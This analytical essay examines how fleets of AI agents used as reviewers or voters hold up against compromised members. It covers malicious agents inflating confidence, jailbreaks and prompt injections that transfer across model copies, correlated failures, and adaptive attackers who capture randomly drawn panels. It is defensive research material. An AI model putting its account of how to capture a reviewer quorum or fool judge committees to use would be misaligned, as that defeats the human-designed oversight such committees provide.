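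A rule based on average confidence cannot tolerate even one member that lies about its confidence. Suppose six sound agents give the right answer with confidence 0.95 and one malicious agent gives a wrong answer with confidence 1.0. The six adopt the wrong answer because the seventh agent is more confident. Even if they didn't, the wrong answer would win because its average confidence would be 1.0, against 0.95 for the right answer.

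Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this and compared it with their own rule, Self-Anchored Consensus. Under that rule, each agent works through the problem and scores every neighbour's answer from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer allows for. It then reads the remaining answers and revises its own. A malicious agent can't inflate its score because it never reports one.

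Each group had seven agents, which could all message one another, and ran for six rounds. Four agents used a strong model. In the first three rows of the table, one of the other three was malicious and two were honest but weaker. In the last row, all three were malicious. The percentages are the accuracy of the four strong agents. The starting figures vary slightly because the researchers ran each rule separately.

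| Task | Strong model | Malicious agents | Before discussion | After confidence weighting | After receiver scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 harder school problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| Common-sense questions, 30 | GPT-5 | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

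A single liar ruined confidence weighting, while receiver scoring preserved most of the strong agents' accuracy. On 30 MATH problems, the researchers also raised the number of malicious agents from one to three by replacing the weak honest ones. The honest agents' majority answer was right 87% of the time with one malicious agent, 83% with two and 93% with three. These results differ by at most three problems, so they show no clear trend.

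In the last row of the table, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they read anyone else's answer. A trusted counter that required four matching answers would have been right every time. Six rounds of scoring and revision lowered the agents' accuracy to 93% and raised the number of model calls from seven to 91. With 13 reviewers, the number would rise from 13 to 169. Where the sound members are already reliable and form a majority, counting independent answers takes fewer model calls and, in this experiment, was more accurate. Discussion is more useful to weak members. On MATH, the fully connected weak agents improved from 26% to 34%.

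Lee and colleagues also give a test for network layouts. They call a network *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. Their rule requires an (F + 1)-robust network, so that discarding F neighbours never splits the fleet into isolated groups. When all 13 reviewers can message one another, the network is 7-robust and F can be six, the same as with a trusted counter. A star or a chain is only 1-robust, so F is zero.

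This guarantees only that an agent discards any answer it scores below the worst answer from a reliable agent. That helps if the agent's scores track correctness, but, as the paper acknowledges, an overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

The malicious agents' messages were also easy to score, because they repeated a weak model's answer to a different question and so were irrelevant to the problem. A plausible wrong answer with a persuasive argument would be harder to filter out, especially when the reviewer is judging a proposal whose merits depend on facts it cannot see.

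### Scoring by separate evaluators

Jo and Park's leaderless design, DecentLLMs, separates the agents that write answers from the agents that evaluate them. Each evaluator gives every answer five marks between 0 and 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' marks by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of marks, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median, which a few extreme values can't move far.

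Jo and Park tested the system's tolerance of malicious evaluators alongside eight honest ones, which ran on a mix of models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten workers, one of them malicious, answered a question. The malicious evaluators gave that worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators and the malicious answer with seven. The test used only one question, so the result is closer to a demonstration than a measured failure rate.

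Seven out of 15 evaluators is still a minority. The paper describes the failure as crossing the median's theoretical limit, but elsewhere it gives that limit as (n − 1)/2, which is seven for 15 evaluators. Staying within the limit probably doesn't prevent this failure, because it only ensures that a minority cannot move the median arbitrarily far, and every mark already lies between 0 and 20. If the honest evaluators disagree and the malicious ones all give the same mark, the median can equal the malicious mark even though most evaluators are honest.

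The honest evaluators did disagree. One incorrect answer received a combined score of 83.0 out of 100, above two correct answers at 80.4 and 55.6. With three to six malicious evaluators, some honest workers' answers already ranked below the malicious one. The attack was also crude. The malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, and the honest evaluators marked the result down heavily.

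Jo and Park also report that DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, against 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum. These figures don't measure tolerance. The researchers didn't have the quorum systems vote, but assumed that each would accept an answer from a certain place in the ranking, such as the middle for a majority quorum, and compared that answer with the top-ranked one.

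### Three corrupted agents out of nine

In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), Quamar, Tastan and colleagues propose SAGE, a system that scores agents without asking how confident they are. An agent's score is the share of the group that gave the same answer, plus 0.5 if the agent passes a consistency test. To pass, the agent must reach the same answer again when given the first 60% of its own response to complete. Answers then flow only from higher-scoring agents to lower-scoring ones. The final decision is a vote over the answers from every stage, with the top agent's answer at each stage counting for 1.5 votes and each other agent's for one.

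The researchers ran nine agents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and corrupted three at random. Each corrupted agent replaced its final answer with a fixed wrong one and claimed to have considered the alternatives. SAGE beat an earlier system, SelfOrg, on all five test sets, using 200 questions from each. The largest gains were 5.8 percentage points on algebra word problems and 4.3 on MATH. The result is weak evidence that SAGE tolerates three corrupted agents out of nine, because the comparison doesn't show how much the attack reduced accuracy.

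Two details made the attack milder than it sounds. The researchers altered the messages that corrupted agents shared but not the consistency test, so a corrupted agent could complete its response honestly, contradict its own false answer and lose the 0.5. An instance that an attacker fully controlled would repeat the false answer. The researchers also gave each corrupted agent its own wrong answer, so each scored only roughly 1/9 for agreement. If all three had given the same wrong answer, each would have scored 3/9.

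Coordination among attackers would matter most on hard questions. A single Qwen2.5-1.5B agent solves about 34% of the problems in the study's hardest arithmetic set, so on average about two of the six sound agents would be correct. Three coordinated attackers could often be the largest group giving the same answer. But copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the sound agents might easily outvote the attackers on some problems and all be wrong on others.

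### How realistic the attackers are

Berdoz and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker with a goal. Their malicious agents were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and they could see earlier rounds and change their proposals. One such agent was enough to keep the group from agreeing, though the difficulty of the task also contributed, and the study tried only one set of hostile instructions. In the other experiments, the malicious agents were weaker models or followed fixed scripts that did not adjust to the fleet's scoring rule.

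The evidence is also limited because, apart from the tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the voting agents ran on small or old models. More capable models should be better at checking answers, which would raise tolerance on mathematics, but they may also write more convincing wrong answers when an attacker controls them. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol can't separate these effects, because its malicious agents only replayed a weak model's text.

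In all five studies the researchers also chose how many agents would be malicious, and which ones, before the run began, so no attacker had to break in. The experiments therefore show what a given number of compromised members does to a fleet, but not how an attacker would reach that number.

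## Does an attack that works on one instance work on the others?

The difficulty of compromising several instances depends on whether an attack that works on one also works on the others. An attacker would need seven separate successes to capture the quorum if the 13 database reviewers had unrelated weaknesses, but one attack may be enough if they all have the same weakness. Engineers use the term *common-mode failure* for a single cause making several components fail in the same way at once.

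### A floor that extra copies cannot lower

He and Yu prove that a shared cause sets a minimum risk of fleet failure, however many copies the operator runs. Take a group of copies of one model with at least q members, enough for a quorum. Let C be an event that makes every copy in the group approve the same bad change, such as a hidden instruction in the proposal that works on all of them. Then

P(the bad change passes) ≥ P(C).

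Whenever C happens, the group supplies at least q approvals, so the change passes. The change may also pass in other ways, so the probability that it passes is at least the probability of C.

He and Yu state this for sound instances that make an honest mistake, but the argument depends only on the votes, so it also applies to compromised instances. Suppose the company goes from 13 reviewers with a quorum of seven to 101 reviewers with a quorum of 51. Event C now produces 101 bad approvals instead of 13, and the floor doesn't change. Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't lower it either, because every copy approves. To lower the floor, the operator has to make C less likely or arrange the fleet so that no single cause reaches q instances.

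Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* to put a number on such a floor. It divides each component's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit one component at a time. The risk to the fleet is then roughly

βp + P(q or more instances fall separately, each with probability (1 − β)p).

The earlier example gave each reviewer a 2% chance of compromise. If 10% of that risk is shared, the floor is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%. The second term adds only about one in a billion, so the total is also 0.2%. That is a million times the 2 in a billion calculated by assuming independence.

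| Instances | Majority compromised, no shared risk | Majority compromised, 10% of risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| 7 | 0.0005% | 0.20% |
| 13 | 0.0000002% | 0.20% |

Going from one instance to three helps a good deal, but going from seven to 13 makes no visible difference. Even when β, the shared fraction of the risk, is tiny, the shared part far exceeds the independent part. If only one ten-thousandth of the risk were shared, adding instances could not bring the risk below 2 in a million, which is still a thousand times the independent figure. Sharing 10% of the risk lowers the chance of a leaked password only from 23% to 21%.

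The model crudely assumes that a cause hits either one instance or all of them, when a real cause might hit five of the 13. The right β also depends on the route of attack. A stolen session that gives an attacker one instance has a β near 0, while an injection in a proposal that all 13 must read could have a β near 1. Engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures, but nobody seems to have published such records for fleets of language models, so the 10% is only an illustration. The nearest evidence comes from trying the same attacks on many models.

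### The same jailbreaks on 150 related models

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the overlap between two models' weaknesses to jailbreaks depends on what the models have in common.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A number called the seed controls the randomness in both stages. The researchers started from 25 "data recipes", different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining documents. For each recipe, they took three models that another project had pretrained with different seeds, and gave two copies of each the same safety training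 with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models, each with about a billion parameters.

Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave each prompt a success rate against each model. The correlation between two models' success rates is near 1 if the rates rise and fall together across the prompts, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so the researchers corrected the correlations for sampling noise.

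| What the two models share | Correlation of weaknesses | Chance that a reliable jailbreak stays reliable | Success of the first model's weakest tenth of prompts on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A "reliable" jailbreak here works at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model, and shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

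Most of the drop in correlation comes from changing the pretraining run, which lowers it by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowers it by another 0.032. The ranking was the same for all 25 recipes. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own machines, with the same seed and the same data in the same order. Tiny differences in how the processors do arithmetic were enough to change the course of training, and the models from these runs correlated at only 0.844. The shared weakness therefore seems to lie in the finished weights, not in the recipe or the seed.

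Chang and colleagues stress the differences between pretraining runs. They sorted many of the prompts by attack template, the wrapper around the harmful request, and compared 91 templates. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. They could also identify a model's pretraining run from its pattern of weaknesses, choosing correctly among 75 candidates every time.

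For a fleet, though, the similarities matter more, because an attacker needs only one template that works well enough on most of the models, not the best one for each. Prompts chosen for their success on one model kept 93% of that success on a model from a separate run. By that measure, a second pretraining run adds very little protection, and it would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

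The absolute figures need some caution because the judging model often mistook refusals for compliance. It put the average success rate at 53%, which an audit of its labels lowered to 28%. Errors that recur on the same prompts for every model would inflate all the correlations, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The gap between models that shared a run and models that didn't remained, at 0.156 using the hand labels and 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers.

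### What follows for exact copies

The 13 reviewers are more alike than any pair in that study because they run on the same weights. Given the same text, each has exactly the same chance of falling for an attack, so the correlation of their weaknesses is 1 by construction.

They still won't all fall together every time, because each instance makes its own random choice of words. If the 13 reviewers read the same proposal with otherwise identical contexts, the number that fall follows the ordinary arithmetic of independent draws:

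| Success rate of the attack on one instance | Chance that it captures seven or more of 13 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.99% |

A vote among copies filters out unreliable attacks but makes reliable ones almost certain to succeed. For example, it protects the company against an injection that works one time in ten, but is worse than a single reviewer against one that works seven times in ten. Lowering the randomness of the model's word choices makes the vote a weaker filter, because the copies then behave more alike.

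Copies can also differ in their context. A reviewer that has just read the company's security policy may resist an instruction that another reviewer follows. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same bare prompts, so their results don't show how much this helps. Context could also make a reviewer easier to compromise, if its saved notes already contain something the attacker planted.

Much of the gap between the 75% in the earlier table and 100% is probably noise rather than real differences between near-identical models. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% will reach the bar of 18 successes out of 20 only about two-thirds of the time, even when the researchers retest the same model.

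The largest models in the study had a billion parameters, so it is unclear how far its results apply to fleets of related but not identical commercial models, which are far bigger and go through much longer safety training. The gap between runs was slightly larger at 150 million and 300 million parameters. Longer safety training might teach separate models the same defences and leave them with the same weaknesses, or it might remove the easy jailbreaks that work on every model and leave only those that work on particular models. All 150 models also shared one architecture and one post-training method, so the 0.779 is not an estimate for models from different companies. Post-training differed only in the order of its examples, so two versions of a model that an operator has fine-tuned on different data could be less alike than 0.984 suggests.

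A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, while a prompt injection gets it to follow instructions from a source it shouldn't obey, so two models might share one weakness and not the other.

### Do different programs fail on different inputs?

If copies of one model don't fail independently, the obvious remedy is to mix models. Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes the majority output. This works very well if the versions fail independently.

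In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

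Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200-case entry test that Knight and Leveson had used. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 times would be expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the programs shared.

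Voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. A single program failed an average of 387 of the million cases, and a majority vote of three programs failed an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at these rates, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million cases.

A larger test gave a less favourable result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and discarded those that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs were fully correct 88% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. The researchers also calculated how much of the gain available under independence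 each vote achieved:

| Versions voting | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore recovered less than half of the gain, compared with about a quarter for copies of one model. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made a little. The most accurate pair of models reached 97%, while the better of the two reached 98% alone. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore make a fleet less accurate.

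Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. Programs that failed on different test cases often contained the same misunderstanding. Measuring diversity from past failures can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are, and an attacker who understands the shared fault could find an input that triggers it in every program that has it.

The overlap looked worse on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. The researchers' score for shared failures was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on unusual ones. Part of that difference arises because there were about twice as many unusual tests, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

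### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

A simple formula turns correlation into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. Suppose that n judges have equal error rates and that each pair of them has an error correlation of ρ. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, which counts as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise. The share of the panel that is wrong then has variance

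σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

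9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes.

Adding judges barely helps. Thirteen such models would be worth 2.3 votes, and an unlimited number could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual weaknesses, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even with access to the correct answers.

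Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so a "wrong" answer is sometimes a minority reading. That probably makes the models' errors look more alike than they would on questions with clear answers. But it can't fully explain the similarity, because human annotators on the same three question sets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

The number is lower for copies of one model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated answers from a single strong model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across the repeated answers and 0.42 across the different models. By the formula, 13 copies would be worth 1.2 independent votes, and 13 different models would be worth 2.2. When each group had three votes, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

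Models can also err together because they read the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models from different developers that used retrieved documents to decide how a bet had turned out. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was wrong 77% of the time. The study attributes most of these shared errors to documents that were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. The database reviewers face the same risk because they all read the same proposal, which the attacker may have written.

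### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The number of effective votes describes how much a panel's vote share varies. Treating 13 reviewers with six effective votes as six independent reviewers can badly understate the risk, because correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine how often a large group fails together.

Three reviewers are enough to show this. Suppose that each is wrong half of the time, and that knowing whether one is wrong tells you nothing about any other one. Every pair then has a correlation of zero. The following three arrangements all fit that description:

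| How the errors combine | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three err independently | 12.5% | 50% |
| The number of errors is always odd | 25% | 25% |
| The number of errors is always even | 0% | 75% |

In the last two rows, each allowed combination is equally likely. Someone who looked only at pairs could not tell these fleets apart, though one of them makes wrong decisions three times as often as another.

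Chen proves the general version: for three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not fix the probability that all of them are wrong. His main example is a *common shock*, in which every model fails with some small probability π and otherwise each fails independently with probability a. For m models, the chance that all are wrong is

π + (1 − π) × a^m,

which falls towards π as m grows and never goes below it. This is the beta-factor model in other notation, and π is the floor.

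The pairwise correlation can be very misleading, as the example of the 13 reviewers shows. If each has a 2% risk of compromise and 10% of that risk is shared, the correlation between any two is only about 0.1, and the formula for effective votes gives 6.0. A majority of six independent reviewers would be compromised about twice in a million, but the actual rate for the 13 is two in a thousand, nearly 900 times as high. He and Yu make the same point about quorums and conclude that designers should measure directly how often many voters approve the same bad change.

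Chen tried to measure the floor by asking 67 models from 21 providers the same questions. In the June 2026 version of the study, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 wrong. That is 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The result looked like direct evidence of a weakness shared across the whole industry.

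In September the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), reported an audit of all 17 problems. Sixteen had grading defects, such as a reference answer that no response could match, and in the other a model's answer had been cut off. The corrected rate is zero. Among the harder mathematics, science and programming questions, the audit also removed every case in which all the models were wrong. The one remaining case is among 124 questions in a general knowledge test, and independent raters found that question ambiguous.

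Chen's proof is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the data. But we have lost the best evidence that such shared failures are common among leading models. Zero out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would still be a high minimum failure rate for a database. The faulty answer key was itself a common-mode failure, since it made 67 models appear to fail at once. This gives some reason to check the 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs on which all nine of Kohli's models disagreed with the human majority. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

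The corrected result is also limited reassurance for a fleet, because a zero rate of all 67 models being wrong together is little evidence of how often a majority would be wrong. An attacker needs only seven of 13 reviewers to approve a change, and a majority is much more likely to be wrong than all 67 models are.

### Mixed committees against prompt injection

Almost all the evidence so far about different models concerns errors that no attacker caused. Nobody was trying to make the contest programs fail or to mislead Kohli's judges. The correlation between models' errors is separate from the correlation between their vulnerabilities to attack, and there are reasons to expect that either could be higher.

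Vulnerability to attack may be less correlated across models than ordinary errors are, because an attack tuned to one model can depend on quirks that other models lack. The changing order of the best jailbreak templates is a sign of this. But an average over ordinary inputs can also understate the danger. The 0.391 in Kohli's study is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs, including 290 that every model got right. An attacker would look for inputs like the 51 that every model got wrong. Ordinary errors may also be spread over several wrong answers, while an injection pushes every model toward the same one.

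The most direct evidence on attacks is more favourable to mixing different models. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. The attacker adds text to an answer to win a better grade, and a search program improves the text by swapping words and paraphrasing. The attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, but 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models.

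That is a large improvement, but the comparison starts from the most vulnerable open model in the study. Voting alone can't explain the drop. If the attack fooled each of seven models 73.8% of the time, independently, it would fool a majority about 92% of the time. The other members must have been harder to fool, either in general or with the same text, and Maloyan credits the variety of the committee. An operator would want to know whether the committee also beat its most resistant member, since panels often did not in the tests of honest errors. The thesis still shows that a company whose only reviewer is a weak model would gain from adding different models.

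It also reports that attacks transferred from one open model to another up to 62.6% of the time. We can use that to see what mixing might do for the database. Suppose the company runs five reviewers on one model, four on a second and four on a third. Any two models have at least eight votes between them, so an attacker who has captured one model needs only one of the other two. If each transfer succeeds with probability 0.626, independently of the other, the attack captures the quorum with probability

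1 − 0.374² ≈ 86%.

With 13 copies of one model, the attacker's chance of success would be close to 100%. A quorum of ten would force the attacker to capture all three models, which lowers the chance to 0.626² ≈ 39%. But any one model could then block every change by rejecting everything. These numbers use the highest transfer rate from a different task, so they are a pessimistic illustration. They show that the benefit depends heavily on how the votes are divided among the models, and that three models provide much less protection than 13 independent reviewers.

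Mixing models makes the database password less safe, because the attacker can choose whichever of the three models is easiest to fool. Mixing also doesn't prevent compromises that start outside the models, such as when an attacker uses a stolen login to access the shared system prompt.

He and Yu therefore credit a mixed committee with a better tolerance only if tests on the operator's own kind of work show that fewer sound members approve the same bad change. They suggest that the results should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if any model, tool or document source changes.

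## What does an attacker gain by choosing targets during the attack?

In the experiments on malicious agents, the researchers chose the malicious agents before each run. A real attacker may be able to wait, see which instances matter for a particular decision, and attack those.

A *fixed attacker*, which cryptographers usually call static, must choose which instances to compromise before the system runs. An *adaptive attacker* can choose after watching the system run. Both can compromise at most f instances, so they differ only in what they know when they choose.

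Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, sorts attackers by how quickly a takeover takes effect:

| Attacker | When the takeover takes effect | Messages the target has already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Before the run | None yet |
| Delayed adaptive | A set time after the attacker picks the target | Stand |
| Weakly adaptive | Once the target has sent its messages for the round | Stand |
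| Adaptive | At once | Stand |
| Strongly adaptive | At once | The attacker can erase any that have not arrived |

Attackers also differ in what they can see. In the full-information model, the attacker reads every message and every member's internal state, and often the only thing it cannot know is the result of future coin tosses. With private channels, it sees who wrote to whom and how much, but not the content. In each round, a *rushing* attacker reads the messages sent to its instances before deciding what those instances will send.

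An attacker who poisoned the saved notes of 100 instances last month is fixed for today's vote. One who can read the load balancer's live logs may be adaptive, because the logs show which instances have just received a proposal. This attacker would have to act quickly, since a vote among language models can take only seconds. Breaking into a server will often take longer, but a prompt injection works as soon as the instance reads it.

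### Drawing 13 reviewers from 1,000

Suppose the company in the database example now runs 1,000 instances. Asking all of them about every change would be expensive, so a trusted program draws a panel of 13 at random for each change, and seven approvals pass it. A fixed attacker already holds 100 of the 1,000. The chance that seven or more of those land on the panel is

P(7 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × C(900, 13 − k) / C(1000, 13), for k from 7 to 13.

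Each term is the number of panels with exactly k compromised members divided by the number of possible panels. These are hypergeometric probabilities, and they sum to 8.47 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 11,800. On average the attacker gets 1.3 seats.

An attacker who sees the panel before it votes, and can act in time, needs to compromise only seven instances. A fixed attacker would need 500 just to have an even chance:

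| Instances held before the draw | Chance of capturing the panel |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0085% |
| 200 | 0.66% |
| 300 | 6.1% |
| 400 | 23% |
| 500 | 50% |

Enlarging the panel helps far more against an attacker who must choose targets before seeing the panel. With 25 members and a quorum of 13, such an attacker holding 100 instances captures about one panel in 11 million. An attacker who sees the panel first needs 13 instances, up from seven with the smaller panel.

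The calculation holds even if one attack compromised all 100 instances, because the panel is drawn at random. But it assumes that the draw doesn't affect which instances are attacked. If the attacker puts an injection in the proposal itself, the injection reaches whichever 13 instances the program picks, so the attacker gets the benefit of choosing targets after the draw without having to see which instances were picked.

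A small risk per draw also adds up. If that risk is 1 in 11,800, a fixed attacker has an even chance of capturing at least one panel after about 8,200 draws. A company that makes 100 changes a day would reach that many draws in 12 weeks, or sooner if the attacker can resubmit rejected changes.

Mistakes by sound reviewers raise the risk further. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, study randomly drawn panels of language model evaluators. For very large fleets they treat each seat as an independent draw, so an attacker who holds 10% of the fleet captures about 1 in 10,000 panels. If each sound reviewer also has a 10% chance of approving the bad change, each seat approves it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and the change passes in about 1 in 190 panels. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which is optimistic for copies of one model.

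Lago and colleagues also collected 40 votes from language models on each of 50 cases. In 47 cases, a random panel of seven votes had at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the majority of all 40. They calculated that 44 cases would still meet that standard if an attacker changed four of the 40 votes in the most harmful direction before the draw. An attacker who waited until after the draw could reverse even a unanimous panel of seven by changing four of its votes. The paper treats the two kinds of attack separately, and its guarantees for sampled panels exclude adaptive corruption.

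### Flipping a coin together

If no trusted program can supply the random numbers for a draw, the instances have to produce them together, and an attacker may interfere. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, introduced the standard version of this problem. Each of n players broadcasts messages, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a single bit, 0 or 1, which the attacker wants to control. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, call a protocol secure if both outcomes keep at least some constant positive probability, however large n is.

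The simplest rule, a majority vote on random bits, withstands about √n adaptive corruptions because random votes mostly cancel out. Suppose 1,001 instances vote, and count each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. Each vote has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add up, so the total has a variance of 1,001 and a standard deviation of about 32. The losing side therefore typically trails by only a few dozen votes.

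If an attacker takes over 32 instances and makes them all vote 1, the total rises by 32 on average, which is one standard deviation, and 1 wins about 85% of the time. With 64 instances, 1 wins about 98% of the time. A strongly adaptive attacker, who reads the votes first, needs only 32 instances to reach 98%, because it can choose instances that voted 0, and changing a 0 to a 1 raises the total by two.

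In the calculation with 32 instances, it didn't matter which ones the attacker chose, so against a majority vote, a fixed attacker, who chooses targets in advance, does just as well as one who chooses during the attack. But much better rules than majority voting exist against fixed attackers. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) lists them. With n players, Ben-Or and Linial's rule withstands about n^0.63 corruptions, and later protocols withstand any fixed share below half. For a million players, leaving aside constant factors, majority voting tolerates about 1,000 corruptions, Ben-Or and Linial's rule about 6,000, and the best protocols nearly 500,000.

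Most of the stronger protocols elect a leader. *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (2025) explains that such a protocol can produce a coin flip with one extra round, in which the elected leader flips a coin and announces the result. A fixed attacker depends on one of its players winning the election. An adaptive attacker can wait for the election to finish and take over the winner, so it needs only one corruption to decide the coin. Goldwasser and colleagues call the approach inherently unsuitable against adaptive attackers. A public panel of 13 has the same weakness, although the attacker has to take over seven members.

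### Can any other rule do better?

Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol could do better than majority voting against adaptive attackers, and the proof took 35 years. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved it for players who each send one bit, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for one-round protocols that ignore the order of the players. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz proved it for every protocol in which each player speaks once (*A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*). Haitner and Karidi-Heller then proved it for protocols with any number of rounds. All but the one-bit result hold only up to logarithmic factors.

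Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attack also shows where √n comes from. At each point in the protocol, the attacker works out the probability that the final bit will be 1. In a majority vote, one message typically changes this probability by about 1/√n. The attacker takes over the next speaker with probability at least roughly 1/√n, or higher if that speaker's message could change the outcome a lot. It then tilts the message towards 1. Over n messages, this comes to about √n takeovers. Each moves the probability of a 1 by about 1/√n, so together they can move it across most of the range from 0 to 1.

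For a fleet of 1,000, the theorem is of little use, and the direct calculation for majority voting is the better guide. In the simplest case, the paper bounds the average number of takeovers by √n × (1 + 1/ε³), where n is the number of players and ε is the chance that the attack fails. For ε = 0.1 the bound is about 1,000√n, which is more than the number of players unless there are over a million.

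The attacker can also sometimes force one outcome but not the other. Suppose each of n players broadcasts a 0 with probability 1/n and otherwise a 1, and the result is 1 only if everybody sends a 1. With no attacker, the result is 1 about 37% of the time. One corrupted player can always force a 0, but corrupting half of the players raises the chance of a 1 only to about 61%. Similarly, if a database change needs a unanimous vote, one compromised reviewer can block it but can't pass it alone.

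### Votes on questions with a clear answer

The √n limit doesn't directly apply to the database reviewers, because their votes are not random bits. When sound instances have a good reason to reject a change, their votes add up instead of cancelling, and the margin grows in proportion to n.

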